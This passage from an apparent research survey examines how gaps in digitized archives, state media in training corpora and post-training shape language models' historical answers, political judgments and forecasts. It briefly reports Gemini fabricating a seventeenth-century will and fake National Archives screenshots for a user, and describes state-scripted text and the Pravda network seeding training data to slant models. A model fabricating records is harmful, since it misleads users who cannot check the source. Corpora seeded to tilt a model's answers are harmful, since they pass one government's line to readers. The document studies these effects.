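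HistBench is a set of 414 questions in 29 ancient and modern languages, some of which require reading manuscripts or images. *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* reports that tools for OCR, translation, image analysis and archive search raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about ten points over GPT-4o with online search. With two attempts at each question, the equipped model reached 36.5%. GPT-4o is more than two years old, so its absolute scores are a poor guide to current systems, but the gain from the tools suggests that ordinary web search misses material that a specialist would know how to find.

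In the test on imperial examinations, retrieval had mixed effects. The seven commercial models averaged 24.5 on factual questions with retrieval, their highest result, but the best prompt without it did almost as well, at 24.2. On historical reasoning, they averaged 17.7 with retrieval and 26.7 when told to act as a historian. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 27.4 with ten retrieved documents to 25.5 with a hundred. Gao and colleagues blame the shortage of good historical material in the collection, which left many passages irrelevant or incomplete.

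The historians' scores on the same test more than doubled when they could use reference works. The comparison somewhat favors the historians, who could choose their sources and knew which ones to trust. But it suggests that the models lacked suitable sources as well as skill. An encyclopedia covers the famous parts of a subject, which a strong model can already answer questions about, but leaves out many of the details that a specialist looks up.

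A search can't reach much of what a model would need, which may be on paper, on unscanned microfilm or behind a paywall. dh+lib's *Show Me the Data* summarises an article by Ahnert, McDonough and Wilson, who describe British historical datasets as increasingly locked behind paywalls or scattered across separate repositories. The number of newspapers a search can reach also varies greatly by place. Newspapers.com, for instance, has most of Nebraska's newspapers from 1910 but almost none of Massachusetts's. A model with a subscription could check a local story in many Nebraska papers, but for a Massachusetts story it would have to rely on other collections or on what historians have written.

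Search could therefore widen the gap between subjects whose sources are well scanned and those whose sources are not. Suppose a model correctly answers 20% of questions about each of two towns from memory. If search adds 50 points, roughly the gain in ListQA, for the town whose newspaper is online and nothing for the other, its scores will be 70% and 20%. None of the tests described here measures this effect. To measure it, researchers could take two newspapers from the same town and year, one scanned and one only on microfilm, write questions about events that only one of the papers reported, and compare scores with and without search. Using a single town would hold constant the amount of web text about the place.

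A model that can't find a record may also invent one. Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine's *My ‘methodology’ was a series of errors* describes how Lyn James, a family historian, asked Gemini for help tracing wills from the Prerogative Court of Canterbury. Gemini produced a fake seventeenth-century will record and fake screenshots of the National Archives' website. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but the danger is greatest for obscure records, because users have few other sources to check the answer against.

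The Seshat team has faced the problem of checking models' output on a much larger scale. It used models to collect data on assassinations, civil wars, rural uprisings and other crises in 571 societies, from the 31st century BCE to the present. *Unravelling Hallucinations* (Holder 2026), a research assistant's account of the project, describes the follow-up work people had to do to check the output.

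## Audits of political and moral judgment

Many questions of judgment have no answer key. Researchers can mark a model wrong for misdating a massacre, but they have no agreed standard for how harshly it should describe the general who ordered it. They therefore study judgment with audits, in which they put the same question to models under different conditions, score how favourable each answer is to a country, person or policy, and look for patterns in the differences.

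The causes an audit can identify depend on what the researchers vary. If one model answers the same question differently in Chinese and English, a likely cause is the text it learned from in each language, although its post-training may also differ between languages. Differences between companies' models are harder to interpret because the companies made different choices at every stage. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version isolates the effect of post-training. But scanned archives and modern web pages both enter in pretraining, so researchers can't separate their effects by comparing answers and have to examine or change the training text instead.

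Many audits use forced-choice questions, in which the model must pick yes or no, or A or B. The answers are easy to score but may reflect a habit unrelated to politics. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), the base version of OLMo answered "no" to all 1,222 questions, and instruction training changed only 66 of the answers. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues warn in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) that answers to such questions change with small differences in wording and may be a poor guide to what a model writes when someone asks for information.

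*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a different objection, that political scientists define ideology as a pattern of positions across issues, not as distance from a neutral point. On that view, an audit can more easily show that two models differ than that one of them is biased.

### Contested events

Scholars agree about some disputed events well enough to provide a standard. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) introduces HistoricalMisinfo, a set of 500 events from 45 countries and regions. Each has a factual account that follows mainstream scholarship and a revisionist account that a government or movement has promoted. For the Kyshtym disaster of 1957, the factual account describes the explosion of a nuclear waste tank, which contaminated villages in the Urals, while the revisionist account describes a small industrial accident.

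A language model wrote 11 requests about each event, including a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label, a social media post and a fact check. Five small and medium-sized models each answered all 5,500 requests. Three other models then judged whether each answer was closer to the factual account or the revisionist one, and the majority decided. The researchers repeated the test with requests worded to encourage the revisionist version, for example by asking for a patriotic perspective.

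| Model | Non-factual answers, neutral request | Non-factual answers, revisionist request |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

The last column mainly shows that these models do as they are told. It says little about their default view of the past.

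When requests were neutral, models rarely endorsed a revisionist account outright. Such endorsements made up 0.8% to 4.2% of non-factual answers. Far more often, a model softened or left out the worst facts, or treated the factual and revisionist accounts as equally valid. An answer might describe a famine that a state had caused as "agricultural difficulties".

The type of request also affected how often the models gave non-factual answers. Social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches produced the most, while fact checks, structured records and textbook chapters produced the fewest. The models' training was the same for every type of request, so these differences come from the task. For example, an 80-word label leaves little room for detail, and a debate has to include the other side.

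The country rates are easy to overread. Iran has the highest rate, 52.7%, but it rests on a single event, and 38 of the 45 countries and regions have five events or fewer. Only seven have enough for a useful comparison:

| Country | Events | Non-factual answers, neutral request |
|---|---|---|
| Guinea | 50 | 38.4% |
| North Korea | 40 | 22.1% |
| Philippines | 30 | 19.9% |
| China | 100 | 17.8% |
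| Japan | 50 | 15.6% |
| Russia and the Soviet Union | 76 | 12.2% |
| Germany | 75 | 11.4% |

Guinea's rate is more than three times Germany's. Ortu and colleagues included Guinea as a country with limited documentation and suggest that a shortage of good English sources may leave models more open to other versions of events. The difference is consistent with gaps in the record affecting judgment, but plain ignorance could produce the same score. Asked for a museum label about the Kyshtym disaster, one model wrongly described a burst dam that had swept away villages, an error that doesn't repeat the Soviet version.

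Fifty events is also a lot for a small country, so the Guinean list probably contains more obscure episodes than the German one. At least one entry is confusing because its title dates Guinea's "Cultural Revolution" to 1960 while its factual account gives 1968. Sorting the models' failures on Guinea into official claims and inventions would show whether models favour the regime's account or don't know what happened.

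The scores also depend on the judge. GPT-4.1 mini's non-factual rate was 8.3% according to one judge and 28.2% according to another, although the judges mostly agreed on which models were best and worst. Five people rated a sample of 30 answers, and the judges' majority verdict matched their ratings 86.2% of the time. No historians took part, and most of the sources were in English or came from Western scholarship.

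Scanned public-domain print can explain little of this. Only 12 of the 500 events happened before 1900, and more than half happened between 1945 and 1990, a period whose newspapers are mostly still in copyright. Differences between the five models could come from their size, their web text or their post-training. Guinea is the case most likely to show an effect of missing documents, but its web coverage is probably thin as well.

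### Political figures

Buyl and colleagues first asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, using open-ended prompts as simple as "Tell me about Edward Snowden" instead of forced choices. In a new conversation, they showed each description to the model that had written it and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They also tagged each figure with political positions, such as support for the European Union or for nationalization, and averaged the ratings for each of 61 tags.

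Models' ratings of political figures varied with the prompt language and the developer's home region. Models prompted in English, French or Spanish were relatively favourable to figures associated with human rights, equality and multiculturalism. Models prompted in Russian were more favourable to figures who supported Russia or the Soviet Union. Chinese models prompted in Chinese rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders higher than American models prompted in English did, and rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists lower.

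Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to figures with progressive views, while Grok was more favourable to advocates of national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Both companies can draw on the same American libraries and English-language web, so gaps in scanning are an unlikely cause. The companies' choices of text and post-training methods are more plausible. The differences between languages could come from web text, old or new, but Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes because most developers disclose too little.

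One weakness of this method is that a model may rate a description as neutral because it shares the description's slant. Another is that the audit included only people who lived until at least 1920 and had a Wikipedia summary in all six languages. It therefore covers people who are already well documented, few of them from Africa, and can't show how models judge someone who appears mainly in a colonial police file.

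*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing historical interpretation. The researchers gave models neutral descriptions of historical events together with conflicting American, British, Soviet and Chinese viewpoints. The models favoured particular national narratives, and instructing them to be unbiased had a limited effect. When the researchers swapped the country labels on the viewpoints, some models detected the inconsistency, while in other cases the bias grew. Some of the preference therefore depends on a country's name rather than the content of its argument. A model could learn this association from archives, web pages or post-training.

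### Comparisons with value surveys

Researchers also compare models with people in different countries by giving the models survey questions and measuring whose answers theirs come closest to. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) summarises work by Santurkar and colleagues, who found that models' answers to opinion surveys correlated with the demographic profile of people overrepresented in web text. Ortu and colleagues cite similar evidence that models lean towards the outlook of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies.

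Such comparisons have the same problems as forced choice, and they also compare a single model with a divided population. If 55% of a country supports the death penalty and a model supports it every time, the model agrees with the majority but represents almost half of the country badly.

The main difficulty in using these audits to study the effect of archives is that survey respondents belong to the present or the recent past. A model that answers like a present-day American college graduate most likely learned to do so from recent web text or post-training, since print from 1890 would have pulled it towards quite different views on marriage or religion. A skew in old print should make a model resemble people of an earlier time. The comparison of talkie with early Gallup polls tested for this resemblance, but it was inconclusive because it used only eight questions.

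### State media in training text

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers and also examined training text. Their six studies, five of them about China, are the best available evidence of how control over what appears online can affect a model's answers.

They began with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches official ideology. They then searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open web corpus. To compare two documents, they counted every sequence of five words in each and calculated

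similarity = Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ*aᵢ*² × √Σ*bᵢ*²)

where *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the number of times sequence *i* appears in the first and second document. If each document contains 100 different sequences, once each, and they share 20, the similarity is 20 / (10 × 10) = 0.2. That was the threshold for a match.

The search matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. This is about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matched documents came from known government or news sites, so a filter that blocked those sites would miss most of the matches.

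Waight and colleagues looked for traces of this material in commercial models by giving them the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they did common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web, so the models had probably seen this wording in training.

Only the training test can show cause and effect. Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model originally trained on very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media with similar topics and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web text without the state-coordinated documents. They then gave all three the same instruction training in English. GPT-4o compared their answers to 144 questions about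 China with those of a version that had received only the instruction training.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Unscripted news and ordinary web text had the same effect, but weaker. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on web text both answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country.

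The 80% figure measures how often the answers shifted, not how far. The new articles also came last in pretraining, which probably increased their influence. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely the test resembles commercial training.

Audits of commercial models fit the same explanation. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions about China without knowing which had originally been written in English and which in Chinese. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for questions about other subjects. Claude and GPT models showed the same tendency with questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party.

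The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The less free a country's press, the more favourable models were to its government in the local language than in English. Unfree countries differ from free ones in many other ways, but the pattern did not appear in questions about the United States and China in the same languages, which is evidence against a general tendency to be positive in those languages. According to Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs*, the pattern was still unmistakable in GPT-5.5. The updated *Cross-National Audit* leaves out questions that a model refused to answer in either language. This hardly affects the results for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5% of questions, but it removes 33.6% of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

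These effects come from recent scripts and from articles that were mostly online from the start, not from scanned historical text. The studies are relevant to archives because they show one way uneven digitization could affect models' judgments. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, repeats its key phrases, and uses a language that is scarce in training data and largely confined to one country.

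A colonial gazette meets the first two conditions but usually not the third, because it was often written in English, French or Portuguese, and models are trained on vast amounts of other text in those languages. A small language whose only scanned print came from a government or a mission would be more exposed. The results by keyword also suggest measuring an archive's share of the text on a particular subject, because a source that makes up under 2% of a corpus can supply a quarter of its text on one topic.

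### When other publishers withdraw

A state can gain influence over training text without publishing more. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million articles by state-owned or state-funded media from FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart. Some of these outlets, such as the BBC, are editorially independent, while governments control others. Among English-language state media pages, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

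Much of the last jump occurred because independent publishers opted out of crawling. After mid-2024, their pages fell several-fold, while pages from controlled outlets changed far less. If a crawl contains 60 controlled pages and 40 independent ones, losing 35 of the independent pages raises the controlled share from 60% to 92%, even though the governments have added nothing. Similarly, when a library scans a colony's official gazette but not its opposition newspapers, it raises the official share of the digitized record.

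Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year. Those labels count the American government's broadcasters, including Voice of America, as controlled, but earlier labels did not. With the 2022 labels, the rise in English is from 33% to 82%. State media of both kinds made up only 0.19% of all English pages in 2025, so even a large change in their balance may have little effect on a model's answers in English. They made up 17.8% of all pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian.

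State media can also influence a model's answers through retrieval. When Li and colleagues gave models a country's state media to consult about territorial disputes, the answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest for English-language articles aimed at foreigners.

Some developers try to remove such material before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a filter for Russian state propaganda. The filter was partly a response to the Pravda network, which published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get into training data than to reach human readers. Filtering like this is itself a political choice, though the team at least explained it publicly. The same method is hard to apply to a colonial archive, because the official papers may be the only written evidence of what happened.

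### The case that post-training swamps the archive

Bladon and Bent present the most direct evidence that post-training matters more than pretraining text. They compared seven base models with their post-trained versions on invented incidents between pairs of countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace, and the other country shoots it down. The model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' positions and kept the 31 scenarios, out of 79, in which models tended to answer the two questions consistently. Their score is

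log *P*(country A) − log *P*(country B)

where *P* is the probability that the model gives to each answer. Zero is neutral, and a score of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of country A. The table shows the average preference for China among the Chinese models, with prompts in English.

| Model | Before post-training | After post-training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
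| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.37 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

The three Western models, from Meta, Google and Mistral, all moved against China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. In total, six of the seven models moved toward their developer's home region. A split at least this lopsided, in either direction, would happen by chance about one time in eight, so the general pattern is less certain than the case of Qwen. Qwen's base model, which according to Bladon and Bent learned mostly from Chinese text, was close to neutral, but the finished model favoured China by about 18 to 1.

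Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99% of their questions, in both English and Chinese. This gap was larger than the one they found between languages. The developers' choice of pretraining text could contribute to it, but post-training is an obvious possible cause. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews research in which base models were often fairly neutral and instruction-tuned ones leaned further left. If developers can shift a model this far with a comparatively small amount of late training, a 10-point Liberal surplus in scanned Victorian newspapers would hardly matter to chatbot users.

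But a neutral score for a base model doesn't prove the model has no leanings. Bladon and Bent concede that their test may not bring them out. The incidents are also invented, so no text in any corpus describes them. A model could have learned a government's account of a real war and still have no preference about an imaginary aircraft. All seven models are small, and some scores are unreliable because the model gave little probability to either answer. Mistral's base model gave the two answers a combined probability of 0.04%.

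Their results also contain a small sign of pretraining's influence. When asked in Chinese instead of English, all seven base models became more favourable to China, by 0.06 to 0.81. Seven shifts in the same direction would be unlikely if the language had no effect, though the models may share much of their training text. The shifts are small compared with the effect of post-training on Qwen.

### The case that archives set a default viewpoint

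The opposite reading starts from the same base models. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classified samples of the English text used to train Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1 in the pretraining corpora. For eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state, they calculated each corpus's stance as

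(supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

and compared it with the positions that the models took. Across the pairs of models and datasets, the average correlation was 0.88. For Olmo 3 it was already 0.92 in the base model, and post-training strengthened positions without reversing any. Political direction therefore seems to be present before post-training begins.

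The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on only eight issues, and the pretraining corpora's stances correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. A model would probably match a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. The post-training data also leaned the same way, even more strongly, with 4.5 to 6.3 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. The pretraining corpora consist largely of modern web pages, so even if the link were causal, we could infer little from it about old print.

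*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) comes closer to showing a cause, though it covers cognitive biases (systematic errors of reasoning) rather than politics. Researchers trained two pretrained models on each other's instruction data. The resulting patterns of bias depended more on which pretrained model was used than on which instructions. In the state-media training test, the slant also survived ordinary instruction training. Those instructions were in English and did not target China, so a developer who tried to remove the slant might well have succeeded.

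Evidence about the effects of old text itself is more limited. Models trained only on text printed before 1931 give answers that modern chatbots reject, and the experiment with outdated bird names led GPT-4.1 to answer from a nineteenth-century viewpoint. Neither result shows that old text affects a chatbot's ordinary answers.

The small share of old print in modern training data also doesn't settle whether it affects models' judgment. Harvard's scanned books, if included once, could make up about as large a share of a recent model's training tokens as state-coordinated material did of the Chinese documents in CulturaX. But the state-coordinated articles repeat a few official positions, while the books contradict one another on almost everything. An archive is more likely to have a similar effect where it holds only one side of a dispute.

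Both readings could be right about different questions. Developers concentrate post-training on subjects they expect to cause trouble, such as race, elections and relations with China. Post-training probably outweighs anything a model learned from old newspapers on those subjects. Few developers are likely to have written examples about a hut tax in 1898, so a model's account of the tax may keep the viewpoint of whatever text it learned from, whether a governor's report or a modern historian's book.

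Research on race gives this idea some support. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* describes a 2024 study in which models showed little prejudice when a prompt stated a person's race but substantial prejudice when the person wrote in African American English. This hidden prejudice was especially strong in models trained with human feedback. Post-training had evidently changed how models responded to a stated race more than how they responded to dialect.

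Researchers could use Olmo 3's public training data to test directly whether archives determine a model's default view of a dispute. They could choose colonial disputes for which the corpus contains mostly official papers, and others for which it contains both sides, matched for the amount of modern writing about them. They could then prompt the base and post-trained versions for open-ended descriptions of each dispute. If archives do determine the default, the base model's descriptions should favour officials more in the one-sided cases. Comparing these with the post-trained version's descriptions would show how much of that difference remains after post-training.

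## Evidence from estimates, forecasts and advice

Forecasts and advice often start from a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in similar cases. For example, someone judging whether a government will survive a crisis may first ask what share of governments survived similar ones. Gaps in the historical record can distort that share even if every document in the record is accurate.

### How missing records distort a base rate

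In this invented example, 20% of Region A's 60 political crises and 50% of Region B's 40 ended in the collapse of the state, so the true rate of collapse across all 100 crises is 32%. The table shows the rate a reader would calculate from the full record and from two incomplete ones.

| What the record contains | Collapses | Other outcomes | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every crisis | 32 | 68 | 32% |
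| Half of region A's crises and a tenth of region B's | 8 | 26 | 24% |
| 90% of collapses and 30% of other outcomes | 28.8 | 20.4 | 59% |

Leaving out most of region B makes the past look safer than it was, because collapse was common there, while leaving out quiet outcomes makes it look more dangerous. Quiet outcomes could easily be left out, since a collapse leaves refugees' letters and foreign dispatches, but a crisis that fizzles out may leave one line in a ledger. Knowing that much of a record is missing is therefore not enough to work out which way an estimate is wrong.

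A shortage of documents from one region is easier to correct. Anyone who knows how many crises each region had can give region A's rate a weight of 60 and region B's a weight of 40, which restores the 32%. No such list helps when quiet outcomes are missing everywhere. In that case

apparent odds = true odds × (share of collapses recorded / share of other outcomes recorded)

The true odds of collapse are 32 to 68, or 0.47. Collapses are three times as likely as other outcomes to enter the record, so the apparent odds are 1.41, which is a rate of 59%. A record with only 9% of collapses and 3% of other outcomes would give the same rate, so scanning more of both in the same proportion would not correct the estimate.

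A language model estimates how often societies collapse without counting cases. It might repeat a historian's estimate, or it might go by how often its training text describes collapses, in which case one famous collapse could count thousands of times. Nobody seems to have tested whether gaps in archives shift models' estimates of base rates. Researchers could ask models how often crises ended in collapse in each region, compare the answers with the Seshat team's data on crises in 571 societies, and check whether the errors vary with the amount of scanned text from each region.

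### Estimates of past weather and political power

The most direct test of models' estimates about the past concerns the weather. In *Who Warmed the Archives?*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) gave six models 702 quotations from chronicles, newspapers and official weather records, mostly in German and dating from 1500 to 2000. The models rated the temperature of each month from −3 (very cold) to +3 (very warm). Creanga and Dinu subtracted historical climatologists' ratings of the same months from the models' ratings, so a positive error means the model rated the month too warm.

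| Model | Error, 1500–1599 | Error, 1850–1899 | Error, 1900–1949 | Trend per century | Trend with dates removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.33 | +0.60 | +1.01 | +0.34 | +0.35 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.53 | +0.50 | +0.59 | +0.27 | +0.27 |
| Kimi-K2.6-Fast | −0.55 | +0.20 | +0.66 | +0.26 | – |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | −0.48 | +0.26 | +0.59 | +0.25 | +0.30 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | −0.30 | +0.33 | +0.64 | +0.20 | – |
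| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.68 | −0.01 | +0.20 | +0.13 | +0.12 |

Compared with the experts' ratings, the models' ratings were too cold for the oldest quotations and mostly too warm for recent ones. The errors shifted towards warmth by 0.13 to 0.34 points per century. Gemini's shift adds up to about 1.4 points on a seven-point scale over four centuries, so a historian who used its ratings to compare 1550 with 1950 would find warming that doesn't appear in the experts' ratings.

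However, the year of a quotation explained only about 1% to 5% of the variation in the errors, so most of the error on any single quotation had other causes. For example, Gemini rated a report of a heatwave in July 1997 at around −1, while the experts rated it +3.

The sampling also changes around 1900. For the earlier centuries, Creanga and Dinu drew 300 quotations, with equal numbers from cold, neutral and warm months in each period. For 1900 to 2000, they reused 402 quotations from another test without balancing them. A model that rates everything near zero will look too warm on a set with many cold months. But the change in sampling can't fully explain the shift towards warmth, because all six models' errors had already moved that way in the balanced sample.

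Creanga and Dinu suggest that the models apply a present-day assumption that the world has warmed. To check whether the models were instead inferring the period from dates, they removed four-digit years and phrases such as *Anno Domini*, then repeated the test with four models. The trend barely changed, so the models can't have depended on those dates. But an assumption that ignored the period would make every century's ratings too warm by a similar amount, without producing a trend. The models were probably still responding to something that changes over time, such as spelling or the layout of official weather reports, which remained in the text. Writers may also have meant different things by a severe frost in 1550 and 1950.

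The study doesn't show that uneven digitization caused the error. The models were given the quotations, and nobody examined or changed their training text. A shortage of scanned weather diaries could lead a model to judge old weather by modern standards, but so could an abundance of modern writing about climate change. Training on old text didn't solve the problem here either. The ratings of GHisBERT, a small model trained from scratch on historical German and then fine-tuned for the task, had a correlation of about zero with the experts' ratings. A simple method based on word frequencies reached 0.32. Gemini matched that correlation, but its average error was almost twice that of the simple method, so correlation alone can miss a bias that matters for comparing centuries.

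Researchers have no independent ratings to check many historical estimates against. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* compared its models' scores for the power of state and society with V-Dem, a database of expert ratings of political systems. The correlation for the power of Chinese society was 0.89. It was 0.66 for decade-to-decade changes, which a shared long-term trend can't inflate. The correlation for changes in state power was near zero in most countries, partly because the V-Dem measure covers only control of territory. The paper warns that V-Dem is almost certainly in the models' training data, so even close agreement could come from the models repeating V-Dem's ratings.

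Models' estimates about the present also tend to be worse for poorer and less connected countries. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found that errors fell as internet access and income per head rose. Depending on the model, internet access explained 8% to 24% of the variation in error between countries, and income 11% to 27%. These correlations can't separate the effect of archives from that of web text.

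### Lookahead bias

Most tests of forecasting use past events, because waiting for future ones takes too long. This creates a risk of lookahead bias, where the outcome to be predicted is already in the model's training data. For example, a model trained on text up to 2024 can name the winner of a 2021 election without any forecasting skill.

Uneven coverage can make a model seem better at forecasting events in one region than in another when it only remembers more of the outcomes there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model correctly forecasts 60% of the elections whose results it doesn't remember, in each of two countries. If it also remembers the results of half the elections in the first country and 5% in the second, it will score 80% in the first and 62% in the second, even though its forecasting skill is the same in both.

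Telling a model to ignore later events can fail here too, as in the share-price research that *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) cites. Masking identifying details in the text reduces the bias but can also distort the meaning.

Dated models avoid the problem because, like historical language models, they learn only from text written before a cutoff. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes one whose pretraining and instruction-training data both stop at 1999, so it can be tested fairly on more than two decades of later events. Researchers can also compare such a model with an ordinary one of similar size to estimate how much the ordinary one gains from hindsight.

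Estimates of that gain differ. *DatedGPT* (2026) introduces twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters each, one for every cutoff year from 2013 to 2024. In a test of predicting share returns from 61,000 sets of company headlines, models whose training text covered the outcomes had a statistically significant advantage. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), which describes an earlier series, found only modest lookahead bias in a similar task. Dated models are much smaller than commercial chatbots and may retain fewer outcomes, so these tests may underestimate the problem in larger models. A cutoff removes knowledge of later events but does not fill any gaps in the coverage of earlier ones.

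### Forecasts of armed conflict

In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) compared forecasts with the amount of news coverage in 22 countries between 2020 and early 2026. The paper measured coverage as the number of English-language news articles per recorded event of political violence or protest. This ranged from 0.29 in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel, a 224-fold gap when calculated from the unrounded figures.

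Nemkova gave two models from 2024 only a country's name and a 30-day period, and asked them whether deaths from armed conflict would exceed 130% of the recent level. Nemkova compared them with a rule that always predicts escalation and with logistic regression, a standard statistical model, which used recent figures on violence but not the country's name. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall as in ListQA.

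| Articles per event | Cases | Escalations | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Always "yes" | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 210 | 53 | 0.403 | 0.323 | 0.403 | 0.400 |
| 2 to 10 | 330 | 74 | 0.386 | 0.356 | 0.366 | 0.408 |
| More than 10 | 120 | 5 | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.080 | 0.370 |

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the least-covered countries. GPT-4o never predicted it in the best-covered countries, so it missed all five escalations there. Nemkova concludes that the models were categorizing countries rather than forecasting, and attributes this to uneven coverage in their training text.

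The evidence that the language models categorized countries is good, but the setup made them likely to do so. A model given only the country and the date has little basis for changing its answer from month to month. The logistic regression used data on recent deaths, so its better scores don't show that the language models failed to use information they were given.

The link to coverage is weaker. Llama also predicted escalation in all 30 test months for Israel, the best-covered country relative to its violence, and in all 30 for Ukraine, which had the most articles overall. Its answers seem to depend on a country's reputation for war. The best-covered group is also a poor test because two of its four countries, Belarus and Poland, had no escalations. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 of the group's cases and was right in 115.

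Giving the models counts of violent events from the previous months made their forecasts worse overall. Llama's score fell from 0.374 to 0.252 and GPT-4o's from 0.333 to 0.168. These counts were older and less detailed than the figures the logistic regression used, so the comparison between the models and the regression is still uneven. The effect varied by country. In Myanmar, which had the least coverage, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.18 to 0.75, though this result is based on three escalations. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) similarly found that adding recent news sometimes improved forecasts and sometimes harmed them, for instance when models gave too much weight to rumours.

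Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, gave GPT-4 news summaries and weekly death counts for five countries. Its average error in estimating deaths fell by 57% for Israel and 45% for Iran, but it didn't fall for Ethiopia, Sudan or Somalia. This pattern is consistent with retrieval helping most where the press publishes most. But the results for Ethiopia are identical with and without the extra material, and GPT-4's figures for Israel reappear in the results for another model, so the tables may contain copying errors.

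All of this coverage is recent news, and most of it was online from the start. Nobody has tested whether scanning older newspapers affects forecasts of conflict.

### Forecasts of elections

Models tend to predict American elections better than those elsewhere. *Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys* (2025) found that they predicted voters less accurately in Chile than in the United States, even after allowing for how well a conventional statistical model could predict each country's voters. *Probing LLM World Models* (2025) found that errors were usually larger for Germany's 2025 federal election than for American elections, although the models it tested are now old.

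A shortage of scanned text probably doesn't explain the German result, since German is well represented among scanned books. Germany also has several parties, which makes its elections harder to predict than a contest between two candidates. A better comparison would use elections with the same number of serious contenders and similarly accurate polls.

Some results from smaller languages look good. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) used survey respondents' social characteristics to simulate the 2021 Czech election, and the GPT-4o models' errors were comparable to those of late opinion polls. But the election took place well before these models were released, so their training data may have included the result.

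Models with similar average errors can also make very different predictions. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) simulated five South Korean elections with Qwen3-30B, a Chinese model, and EXAONE-4.0-32B, a Korean one. Their average errors were 6.5 and 7.8 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for the final polls. Qwen predicted the winner in all three presidential elections but in neither general election. EXAONE predicted both general elections correctly but missed the presidential winner in 2025. In one race, the two models erred by 11.8 and 17.2 points in opposite directions. A shared gap in the record would not by itself explain opposite errors, so differences in the companies' choices of training text or in post-training probably matter more here.

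### The same problem in different places

Researchers can test models' advice by changing only the place in a problem. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 legal problems from Reddit posts, removed details that gave away the location, and set each problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. One problem was how long a landlord could keep a tenant's deposit. They asked three models from 2024 to name and summarise the relevant law, and lawyers checked all 900 answers against the text of the law.

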